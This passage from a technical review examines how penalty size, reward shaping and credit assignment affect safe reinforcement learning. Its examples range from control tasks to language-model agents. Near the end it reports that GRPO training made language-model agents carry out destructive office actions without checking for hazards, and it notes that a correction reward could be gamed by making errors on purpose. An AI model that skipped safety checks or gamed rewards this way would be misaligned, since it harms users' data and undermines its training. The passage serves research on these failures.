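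With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the formula gives a penalty of 273 for 100 states and 2.3 million for 1,000 states. For environments with random transitions, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of length $n$. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.1, this can multiply the penalty for 100 states by up to 10^100, so the threshold is finite but too large to use in practice.

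### How the rest of the reward changes the threshold

The threshold depends on the whole reward function. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough, because an agent that fails gives up the reward anyway.

Designers often add rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. When the researchers gave the satellite a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could now collect reward while flying through the target zone too fast to recover. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136, because some safe states now gave less reward. A designer who changes the task reward should therefore check the penalty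 again, even if the change doesn't involve crashing.

### The Minmax penalty

In a random environment, even the best policy may fail. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They study undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends at a goal or a violation, and look for a penalty that always produces a safe policy.

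In one example with four states, the agent starts in $s_0$ and loses 1 per move. One action leads to the unsafe state $s_1$, which ends the episode. The other leads to $s_2$ and from there to the goal $s_3$. The safe route gives a total reward of −2 and the unsafe one −1, so without a special penalty the agent heads for the unsafe state. The safe route is better only if the reward for entering $s_1$ is below −2.

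Now suppose that each move goes wrong with probability $p$. At $s_0$ the agent then ends up in the state it did not choose, and at $s_2$ it stays where it is. Choosing the safe route no longer guarantees safety, so the agent gains less by choosing it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues capture this with two quantities:

- The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
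- The controllability $C$ (unrelated to the per-step penalty) measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two policies, take the state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most. $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

The definition of $C$ makes sense only for pairs of policies that differ in safety. Taken literally, it also includes pairs that are equally safe everywhere, such as two safe routes to the same goal, and any such pair makes $C = 0$. With this restriction, $C$ is 1 in any environment without randomness and approaches 0 as the agent loses control over where it ends up.

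The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

$$\bar R = \min\left\{r_{\min},\; (r_{\min}-r_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

An unsafe policy can gain at most about $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})D$ in ordinary rewards, and it raises the risk of a violation by at least $C$ in some state. The penalty times $C$ must therefore exceed the possible gain.

For the chain at $p$ = 0, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so the formula gives −2, which is the correct threshold. At $p$ = 0.25, $D$ is still 2 but $C$ falls to 0.5, so the formula gives −4, although comparing the two routes directly shows that any penalty below −2.33 would work. The Minmax penalty is large enough, but it is not always the smallest that works, which contradicts the second half of the paper's theorem, that every smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. One of the paper's plots also contradicts the theorem, since a penalty based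 on $C$ alone, which is smaller, also produces safe policies when $p$ is near 0.5.

Calculating $D$ and $C$ would mean examining every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use an estimate. During training, the program tracks the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received and the lowest and highest state values it has estimated. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the lowest state value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is smaller.

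The estimate leaves out $C$, as if the agent had full control. Accidents partly make up for this, because they lower the estimated values of nearby states and so increase the next penalty. However, the penalty can only grow, so if the agent badly misjudges even one state early in training, the effect is permanent.

In a grid world with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The penalty that the program estimated balanced safety and learning speed well over 70 runs. When more of the moves were random, the program estimated a larger penalty, but failures still became more common because the agent started next to the lava.

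A harder test used a Safety Gym task in which a robot had to reach a series of goals and any collision ended the episode. Constrained Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method and a standard algorithm all earned high returns but kept colliding, even though the two constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. With the estimated penalty, the standard algorithm had far fewer collisions over ten runs but earned somewhat less. The method works only for violations that end the episode, and it treats all of them as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest giving less serious violations a smaller weight, so that breaking a vase counts for less than hitting a baby.

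### When no finite penalty is exact

Some learning algorithms help the agent explore by giving it a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a temperature α. The best policy then gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can make such a policy completely safe. SMBPO is built on an algorithm of this kind.

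Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one whose value is lower by 5. It picks the fatal action 0.7 per cent of the time at temperature α = 1 and 7.6 per cent of the time at α = 2. To bring the rate back to 0.7 per cent at α = 2, the difference in value has to double to 10. The penalty must therefore grow with the temperature.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty brings the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level. They also prove that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the agent is safe if it always takes its most likely action, as designers often have it do after training. Such an agent also tends to stay away from dangerous states, because the states near them have fewer safe actions and so earn less of the bonus for randomness. In a pendulum test, agents trained at higher temperatures, which give this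 bonus more weight, held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances.

The shape of the penalty also affects how large it must be. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, a smooth penalty such as the square of the excess cost typically matches the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Suppose the car at the red light gains 4$p$ by running it with probability $p$. A linear penalty ρ$p$ makes the car always stop once ρ exceeds 4. With a squared penalty ρ$p^2$, the best choice is $p$ = 2/ρ, so the car runs the light 20 per cent of the time at ρ = 10 and still 2 per cent at ρ = 100. This happens because, near $p$ = 0, a small increase in $p$ adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, while the gain per unit of $p$ is still 4.

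### When the rule allows some risk

Massiani and colleagues' theorem applies only if the permitted risk is zero. They show why with a system that has one safe state and one failure state. In the safe state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. They set γ = 0.1, so the reward, which arrives one step later, is worth 0.1. The penalty arrives a step after that, so it is worth 0.01 times its size. The discounted risk of failure is also 0.1.

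Suppose the rule permits a discounted risk of 0.01. Considering only the first choice, as the paper does, let θ be the probability of the risky action. The agent should maximise 0.1θ while keeping 0.1θ at or below 0.01, so the right answer is θ = 0.1. With a penalty $P$ in place of the limit, the agent maximises

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1P).$$

If $P$ is below 10, the best θ is 1 and the agent always fails. If $P$ is above 10, the best θ is 0 and the agent is more careful than necessary. At exactly 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so the right policy and the policy that always fails are both optimal, and the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

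The car that could run one red light in four had the same kind of tie, at a penalty of 4. The penalty that produces a tie does not depend on how much risk the designer wants to allow. A permitted risk of 0.05 would also give $P$ = 10, although the right θ would then be 0.5.

When the limit on violations is zero, a large penalty has the same effect as deleting every action that leaves the viability kernel. This leaves an ordinary decision problem, in which some best policy always takes the same action in the same state. When the limit is above zero, the agent may need to take one of those actions some of the time, and no single penalty makes it do so at the right rate.

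Thomas and colleagues run into a related difficulty in an appendix on random environments, where they look for a $C$ that makes every action with a risk below $p$ better than every action with a risk of $p$ or more. Their formula divides by $q\gamma^H - p$, where $q$ is the minimum probability that a risky action leads to a violation within $H$ steps. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so the divisor is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive $C$ satisfies their original inequality. A more basic problem is that two actions with risks of 4.9 and 5.1 per cent have almost the same expected penalty, so a small difference in reward decides between them, whatever the designer's limit.

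A designer may also set a limit that no policy can meet, in which case raising the penalty is pointless. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies worst-case limits to training language models, suggests checking for this first.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a penalty. Their agent learns a safety value, based on the smallest margin to danger along its future path, and uses it to cap the value of each action. When the cap is higher than the expected task return, the agent pursues the task. Otherwise, it tries to increase its safety. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained agents had almost no violations. The designer still has to choose a scale, because the method compares a safety margin with a sum of rewards and needs a scaling function to make them comparable.

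## How a penalty reaches the action that caused it

Even a large enough penalty can fail if the learning algorithm attributes it to harmless actions between the mistake and the violation instead of to the mistake. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a reward or penalty. Adalat and Belardinelli rely on credit assignment but discuss it in only one sentence, which says it can carry the clamp's penalty back to the unsafe action. How quickly and accurately this happens depends on the learning algorithm.

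### One step back per episode

Suppose a car accelerates on an icy hill above a junction, then slides for three steps and runs a red light on the third. The violation brings a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. The unsafe action is accelerating, which happens three transitions before the violation.

One-step Q-learning updates the estimate for each action as the agent takes it:

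$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right].$$

Here α is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions $b$ available there. The part in brackets is the new evidence, and the gap between it and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error. Suppose that α is 1, so that new evidence replaces the old estimate completely, that γ is 0.99, and that the car has only one possible action while it slides. The estimates after each episode are then:

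| Episode | Accelerate | Slide, step 1 | Slide, step 2 | Slide, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −99 | −100 |
| 3 | 0 | −98.0 | −99 | −100 |
| 4 | −97.0 | −98.0 | −99 | −100 |

The penalty moves back one transition per episode and reaches the unsafe action in the fourth episode, so the car must run the light four times before the penalty changes its estimate for accelerating.

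Learning is slower in random environments because the learning rate has to be lower. With α = 0.1, the estimate for accelerating moves about 1 per cent of the way to its final value after ten violations and gets halfway after 37. If the violation came ten transitions after the mistake, getting halfway would take about 107 violations. It would take more than 20,000 if the learning rate also shrank over time so that each estimate was the plain average of its updates. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on delayed rewards, proves that the number of updates one-step methods need can grow exponentially with the delay.

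The order of the updates also matters. With α = 1, a program that stores the episode and updates its steps from last to first could carry the penalty all the way back after one violation.

### A way out stops the penalty

Now suppose the car can steer into a gravel escape lane at the second step of the slide and stop safely. The value of that state is the maximum over its actions, so it stays at 0 even after the agent has learned that sliding on is worth −99. The penalty therefore does not propagate to earlier steps, and accelerating keeps its value of 0. That value is correct for an agent that always takes the lane, because it can accelerate without running the light.

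If the state is irrecoverable, every action in it eventually gets a bad estimate, and the penalty passes back to the action that led there. But the agent has to try every action in the state first, because an untried action still has its starting value of 0. Suppose the car has two actions at each step of the slide and neither helps. If the agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, the penalty reaches the acceleration in episode 7 instead of episode 4. With five useless actions per step, it takes 16 episodes. If each action also leads to a different state, the agent has to try all 5³ = 125 ways of sliding into the junction.

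In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use this property of the maximum to look for irrecoverable states in hospital records of patients with sepsis. Their reward is −1 for a death and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The optimal value of a treatment is then the negative of the lowest probability of death achievable after it. They prove that all treatments in a state have the value −1 if and only if the state is irrecoverable. They also derive a limit on how often a policy should choose a treatment. If a treatment has a value of −0.8, the policy should choose it with a probability of at most 20 per cent.

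Fatemi and colleagues estimate that 12 per cent of the treatments that terminally ill patients received reduced their chance of survival. Nobody can check what would have happened under another treatment, so this figure depends on the learned values. They note that neural networks tend to overestimate values, which makes the method miss some dangerous states. The method judges a state by the maximum value over its actions, so one overestimated action is enough to make an irrecoverable state look safe.

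Using the maximum also means assuming that the agent will choose well later. Some algorithms instead average over the actions the agent takes. If the car takes the escape lane nine times out of ten, the second slide state is worth 0.1 × (−99) = −9.9, and a tenth of the penalty passes back. This estimate is more accurate for an agent that still makes mistakes, but it changes whenever the agent's behaviour does.

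### Reaching further back

An algorithm can avoid passing the penalty back one step at a time by crediting each action with all the rewards that followed it. On the icy hill, accelerating then receives a return of −97 after a single violation. These returns are noisy because they also include the effects of every later action and random event. If one action leads to an accident in 5 per cent of episodes and another in 6 per cent, the agent needs about 4,200 episodes with each before the difference in their accident rates is twice its standard error.

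With eligibility traces, the algorithm keeps a record of recent actions and applies each new temporal-difference error to all of them, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step since the action. The parameter λ sets the balance between short-term and long-term credit, from 0, where only the latest action is updated, to 1, where the result matches the full return.

Generalised advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), uses the same weights to estimate an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour:

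$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With γ = 0.99, an error at the violation counts towards an earlier action as follows:

| Steps between action and error | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

At λ = 0.95, a common setting, an error 50 steps after the mistake has almost no direct effect on it. The designer would need a penalty about 20 times as large to make up for this, which would also penalize all the harmless actions nearer the violation about 20 times as much.

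A learned value function makes this less of a problem. Once $V$ has learned that the first slide state is worth −98, the error occurs when the car accelerates, where δ = 0.99 × (−98) − 0 ≈ −97 and the weight is 1. The later errors are all zero because each step of the slide turns out as predicted, so the actions during the slide receive no blame. The weight of 0.05 therefore matters mainly early in training, before the value function has learned which states lead to violations. But if the state doesn't show whether the brakes are overheated, the value function can't learn this, and the error will still occur at the crash.

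### What a clamp does to the signal

Take a car that earns 1 per step in an endless episode. At γ = 0.99 its value estimate is 100. A one-off penalty of 3 produces an error of −3 at the violation, because the car can expect to earn as much afterwards as before. With a reward clamp, the value of the next state drops at once to ζ/(1 − γ), and the error is

$$\delta = \zeta + \gamma\,\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma} - V(s) = \frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma} - V(s).$$

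This error is −100 at ζ = 0 and −200 at ζ = −1. Because it includes all the lost future reward at once, even an action 50 steps earlier receives about −5 at ζ = 0, which is larger in magnitude than what the violating action itself receives from the one-off penalty.

The formula assumes that the agent's value estimates for clamped states are already accurate. A neural network that was never trained on states with the violation flag on may give the state after a violation nearly the same value as before, about 100. The first error at ζ = 0 is then only 0 + 99 − 100 = −1, and the network has to learn the rest of the drop in value from many clamped steps. A program can avoid this by using ζ/(1 − γ) as the value of the next state, much as Thomas and colleagues do with their absorbing penalty. In an episode with a known end, it would use the sum of the remaining clamped rewards instead.

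Programs that end the episode at a violation usually assign the final state a value of 0. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) criticises this because 0 can be better than continuing when ordinary rewards are negative, and proposes a deliberately low value instead. In simulations and on real robots, agents trained this way learned tasks with badly designed rewards where the usual method failed.

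### Blame without the violation flag

If the agent's state has no violation flag, the value function cannot drop at the violation, because the road looks the same as before. With ζ = −1, the error for running the light is −1 + 99 − 100 = −2. The error is also −2 at each later step, when the car drives normally but receives −1 instead of the expected 1. One-step learning therefore penalizes each harmless step after the violation as much as the violation itself.

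The table gives the advantage estimates at λ = 0.95 when many steps remain and the agent has not yet adjusted its values for unflagged states.

| Action | With flag | Without flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps before the violation | −108 | −18 |
| The violation | −200 | −34 |
| 10 steps after the violation | 0 | −34 |

Harmless actions before the violation receive some blame in both cases, but this matters less over many episodes because the same actions also come before legal crossings. Without the flag, driving normally past the light looks as bad as running it. While violations are common, the agent may therefore learn to stop past the light even after crossing on green. Setting λ to 1 restores the full −200 for the violation but also gives −200 to every harmless step soon after it.

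If a designer can't add a flag to the state, they can end the episode at the violation and apply a single penalty for the lost future reward. Because no later steps remain, the penalty can't be wrongly attributed to them.

### A separate critic for risk

In all these methods, the penalty travels through the same estimates as the ordinary rewards. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give risk its own critic, a network that estimates only the discounted probability of a future violation:

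$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic has its own discount factor, so the designer can make the agent give more weight to distant violations without changing how it values the task. When the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained to reduce risk, takes over.

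The risk estimate still moves back through the states step by step. As *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out, an agent that learns risk by temporal differences has to visit the error states repeatedly. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore first train the critic on recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision. When a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but results were much worse with fewer.

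Handing control to a recovery policy creates its own credit assignment problem. Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the program stores "brake" with the outcome, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal. The researchers therefore store the proposed action, so that the task policy learns what happens when it proposes accelerating. Without this change, the arm rarely completed the task.

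During training, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in a test on a surgical robot. One competing method used an ordinary reward penalty, but its agent had no access to the recorded violations. Four others used the same pretrained critic within a single policy, so Recovery RL's advantage over them is better evidence that separating the two policies helps.

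The critic measures risk under the agent's current behaviour, so a safe state can look irrecoverable if the agent still handles it badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) instead uses the risk under the best possible behaviour. That risk is 0 in a safe state and at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ in a state from which failure is certain within $H$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the two risks differ by at least 0.91, so it is easy to set a threshold between them if the estimates are accurate.

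### Penalties before the violation

A risk estimate can also change the reward itself, so that the agent is penalized as soon as it gets into danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, train a "fear model" to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program labels all the states within the radius as dangerous. In each Q-learning update, it subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a factor λ (unrelated to the λ of eligibility traces), from the target. The penalty can therefore cover all the states within the radius at once, without moving back one transition at a time.

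The fear model was also meant to solve a second problem: a penalty can reach the right action but later lose its effect. A deep Q-network learns from a store of recent experience. As the agent improves, violations become rare and drop out of the store, and the network can then return to its old mistake. In a simple test, a player earned more reward the higher they stood on a hill, but fell off if they went too far. The standard network learned to stay on the hill, but later began always walking towards the edge. The fear model prevents this by keeping its own permanent store of dangerous states and drawing half its training examples from there. Agents with the fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often to the standard network did not help.

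The radius has to include steps at which the agent can still avoid failure. In Cartpole, a radius of 5 steps worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, the model predicted danger only in the last five steps, when the pole was already bound to fall. The researchers settled on a radius of 20.

A wide radius also penalises states from which the agent could easily have recovered. Lipton and colleagues prove that this lowers average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy visits dangerous states and ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the hill test λ was 40, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.025. That could be a serious limitation for a car that has to pass close to pedestrians all day.

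Zhang and Guo's classifier, introduced in the discussion of penalty size, uses frequencies to separate the actions that cause violations from those that just happen to occur in the same episodes. It compares how common each action is in episodes that ended in a violation with how common it is across all episodes. If 10 per cent of episodes end in a violation, an action that is equally common in all episodes gets an estimated risk of 10 per cent, while one that occurs only in the episodes with violations gets 100 per cent.

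Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, multiply the reward by a risk-dependent factor instead of subtracting a penalty. With their parameter λ set to 1, a risk of 0.3 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.7. They compared their method with six others, including a version with only the fixed penalty at the violation, on seven simulated robot tasks, with pretraining disabled for all methods. Their method generally had fewer violations, with similar or higher returns.

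Learned fear can help even when the environment gives no penalty. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and Sahin (2025) used a network with an added memory to generate an internal penalty near terminal states that provide no feedback, and the agent learned to avoid those states. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

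### Penalising a safety filter's corrections

The delay disappears if a program can recognise an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. A safety filter does this by checking each proposed action against a model of the system and, if necessary, replacing it with the closest safe one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, charge the agent for the size of the correction:

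$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2.$$

Here α is the weight of the penalty. The agent receives the penalty on the same step as its mistake, and the penalty is larger when the proposed action needed a larger change. Without it, the filter would correct every mistake without reducing the agent's reward, and the agent would have little incentive to stop making them.

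The researchers trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a filter that looked 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. With the filter, 0.22 per cent of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67 to 83 per cent for agents that trained without it and received fixed penalties of various sizes, including zero. The violations with the filter occurred because the researchers had loosened its limits slightly to make training practical. With the filter on during testing, the best return was 214 out of 250, against 210 for the best agent trained without it.

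The weight of the penalty determined how much the agents depended on the filter. When the researchers switched it off after training, the average return at α = 1 fell from 214 to 31. At α = 10 it stayed at 211, but all the agents broke some limits without the filter. Penalizing corrections is therefore a good way to train an agent that will keep its filter, but it doesn't justify removing the filter. The method also needs a model accurate enough to predict which actions are unsafe, and each training step took about five times as long in this simulation.

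### Redistributing the return

After an episode ends, RUDDER moves the penalty to the action that caused it. A recurrent network processes the episode and predicts the total return at each step. The change in the prediction becomes the new reward for that step. On the icy hill, without discounting, a well-trained network predicts 0 before the car accelerates and −100 immediately after, so the acceleration receives −100, and the slide and the violation receive 0.

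The new rewards have the same sum as the old ones. If the network's predictions are wrong, the program adds the difference at the end of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, for undiscounted returns, redistribution therefore leaves the best policies unchanged, even when the network is inaccurate.

One of RUDDER's tests resembles a safety problem with the signs reversed. The right first two moves on a grid give a reward of −50 immediately and +150 at the end of the episode, 18 steps later, while all other openings give +50 immediately. The moves in between have no effect. As the delay grew, RUDDER learned the task exponentially faster than Q-learning or a related algorithm with eligibility traces at λ = 0.9. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and the same algorithm without redistribution had the higher score in 23. According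 to the paper, the network takes time to train, has trouble with very long episodes and can introduce misleading rewards.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods, including one that gives every step an equal share of the return. In a 20-step episode, a penalty of 100 would become 5 per step, so the agent could identify the action that caused the penalty only by comparing many episodes.

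### Language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same problem on long tasks that use tools such as search engines or a command line. GRPO, a common training method, compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. It then gives every token (word or piece of a word) the model wrote in an attempt the same score based on that comparison, as *Self-Credit* (2026) describes. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one of fifty turns, the other 49 turns get the same blame. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) argues that such scores do not identify which step changed the outcome.

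Many newer methods assign credit by turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes one that treats each complete response and the environment's reply as a single action, and another that trains a critic on individual steps with temporal differences and generalised advantage estimation. Counting in turns greatly shortens the delay between an action and its penalty. At γλ = 0.94, a violation ten turns later has a weight of 0.54, but if each turn has 500 tokens and the algorithm counts tokens, the weight is practically zero. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives another reason for larger units: earlier work had found value estimates for single tokens unreliable, whereas a tool-use episode has fewer than ten segment boundaries, each with a large change in context. *VETTA* (2026) combines separate value estimates for turns and tokens.

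Turn-level feedback can still penalize the wrong turn. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a shopping agent that picks the wrong item, checks its stock, keeps using it after a message reveals the mismatch, and finally corrects the order. The stock check also concerned the wrong item, but it deserves no penalty because nothing visible at that point showed the error. In their method, a judge model reviews the whole episode to find possible errors, then assesses selected steps using only what the agent could see at the time. The original choice and the failure to react to the message each receive half of the penalty for the wrong item.

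The correction earns some credit, but the method caps it at a fraction of the penalty for the original mistake. Otherwise, the agent could increase its reward by making errors just to fix them. With models of 8 billion parameters, the method scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks, by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Diao and colleagues caution that the cap works only if the judge has traced the error to the right step, and that even then it does not guarantee how the trained model will behave.

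## When a larger penalty does not make the agent safer

A designer can multiply a penalty by ten and see little change in the agent's behavior, or see the agent stop attempting its task. This can happen when the training program rescales rewards before the agent learns from them, as many do, or when the agent stops exploring long before it finds a good policy. The thresholds for a penalty assume that the agent learns from the number the designer wrote and eventually finds the best policy for it.

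### Reward clipping

A program that clips rewards to the range −1 to +1 turns a penalty of 100 into a penalty of 1. In the red-light example, the car's reward on the step when it runs the light is 1 minus the penalty. If the penalty is 2 or more, clipping turns this reward into −1. Running the light at step 8 then returns 7 − 1 + 12 = 18, which is still more than the 16 for waiting. Without clipping, any one-off penalty above 4 would deter the violation, but with clipping none does. Clipping also makes the penalties for scraping a kerb and hitting a pedestrian equal if the designer sets both high.

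Shrinking the ordinary rewards avoids the problem. If driving earns 0.1 per step, waiting returns 1.6 and running the light returns 0.7 − 1 + 1.2 = 0.9. A reward clamp is less sensitive to clipping because much of its effect comes from removing rewards. At ζ = 0, the car that runs the light finishes with a return of 7 whether or not the program clips rewards.

### Group standardisation

GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task, has a similar effect on large penalties. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that $G - 1$ attempts earn $r$ and one violates a rule and earns $r - C$. The mean is $r - C/G$, so the violator lies $C(G-1)/G$ below it and each of the others lies $C/G$ above it. The standard deviation is

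$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\left[\left(\frac{C(G-1)}{G}\right)^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{C}{G}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{C\sqrt{G-1}}{G},$$

and the violator's advantage is

$$-\frac{C(G-1)/G}{C\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The penalty $C$ cancels out. In a group of eight, the violator receives an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, and each of the others receives +0.38. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with $G - 1$ instead of $G$, which changes −2.65 to −2.47, but the penalty still cancels.) A reward clamp has the same problem, because GRPO uses only each attempt's total reward, and lowering ζ lowers the violator's total just as raising $C$ does.

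*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the penalty grows, the advantages also approach a fixed limit when the other attempts earn different rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts in a group violate the rule and receive the same penalty, the advantage of each violating attempt approaches $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. With four violations in a group of eight, that limit is only −1.

Most tasks have more than two outcomes. Suppose an agent can act directly and earn 1, or check for danger first and earn 0.8 because the check takes time. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight attempts, with one attempt in each group that checks first.

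| Attempt | One violator, reward −1 | One violator, reward −8 | No violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly and succeeds | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Checks first | 0.11 | 0.32 | −2.65 |
| Violates the rule | −2.63 | −2.65 | – |

Making the penalty for a violation eight times as large barely changes the violator's advantage. It raises the advantage of checking, but checking still ranks below acting directly and avoiding the penalty.

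### Rare violations

If no attempt in a group commits a violation, the penalty has no effect on that group, however large it is. In the last column of the table, the attempt that checks is the worst in its group and receives −2.65, the same as a lone catastrophe, because dividing by the group's spread gives a difference of 0.2 the same weight as a difference of 200.

Whether the agent learns to check therefore depends on how often a group contains no violation. Suppose one attempt in each group checks and each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of a violation. In groups of eight, 48 per cent of groups contain no violation. Even with an infinitely large penalty, checking then has an average advantage of about −1.0, so GRPO trains the agent to stop checking. In groups of 32, only 4 per cent contain no violation, and the average advantage is about +0.1. If the chance of a violation is 2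 per cent, however, the average advantage is −2.9 even in groups of 32. Larger groups can help when a larger penalty cannot, but they need to be larger still when violations are rarer.

### The SafeTask experiments

Dong and colleagues tested larger penalties on language-model agents. Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 office tasks in 64 business areas, 377 of them for testing. Every request is harmless, but a hidden hazard sometimes makes the obvious way of carrying it out disastrous. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete three old tables of price overrides. Usually nothing depends on them, but in 10 per cent of episodes a nightly job still uses them, and they contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The agent can find this out with one extra tool call.

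Across all tasks, 12.4 per cent of episodes contain a hazard. The agent earns up to 1 for completing the task and loses a little for each tool call and each check. A catastrophe replaces the whole reward with a penalty (median 0.7). The table shows the percentage of hazardous test episodes in which the agent caused harm.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
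| None, but with a prompt to check first | 85.5 | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| Risk-averse objective (TAP) | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

GRPO training made every model more dangerous, even with a penalty eight times as large. Dong and colleagues add that where the larger penalty reduced harm, the agents did not check more often.

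Plain GRPO was maximising its reward, since the researchers kept only tasks in which acting directly earns 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe method. The results for the larger penalties are more surprising. Suppose one in ten direct attempts ends in a catastrophe, with a penalty of 0.7. Multiplying the penalty by eight then lowers the average reward for acting directly by 0.1 × 7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is more than the largest gap of 0.30, so an agent that maximised the average of the unscaled rewards would start checking.

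Standardisation is a good explanation for why this did not happen, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The groups had 32 attempts, and in the calculation above, a very large penalty slightly favours checking at that size once the risk exceeds about 9 per cent. Training lasted only 40 steps, which may have been too few for such a weak signal to change the agents' behaviour. A run that kept the larger penalty and the ordinary average reward, but did not divide by the group's spread, would have settled the question. Each request to Qwen and Gemma also ended with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible, which probably made all their figures worse.

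Training on more hazardous episodes would address the rarity of hazards. In two other benchmarks, Dong and colleagues made hazards appear in 40 per cent of training episodes so that every group would contain some. They gave those episodes less weight to match an assumed real rate of 10 per cent. Without this correction, the average loss from acting without checking would be four times as large, and the agent would check more often than the real risk justifies. That may be acceptable when mistakes are irreversible.

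### Agents that stop exploring

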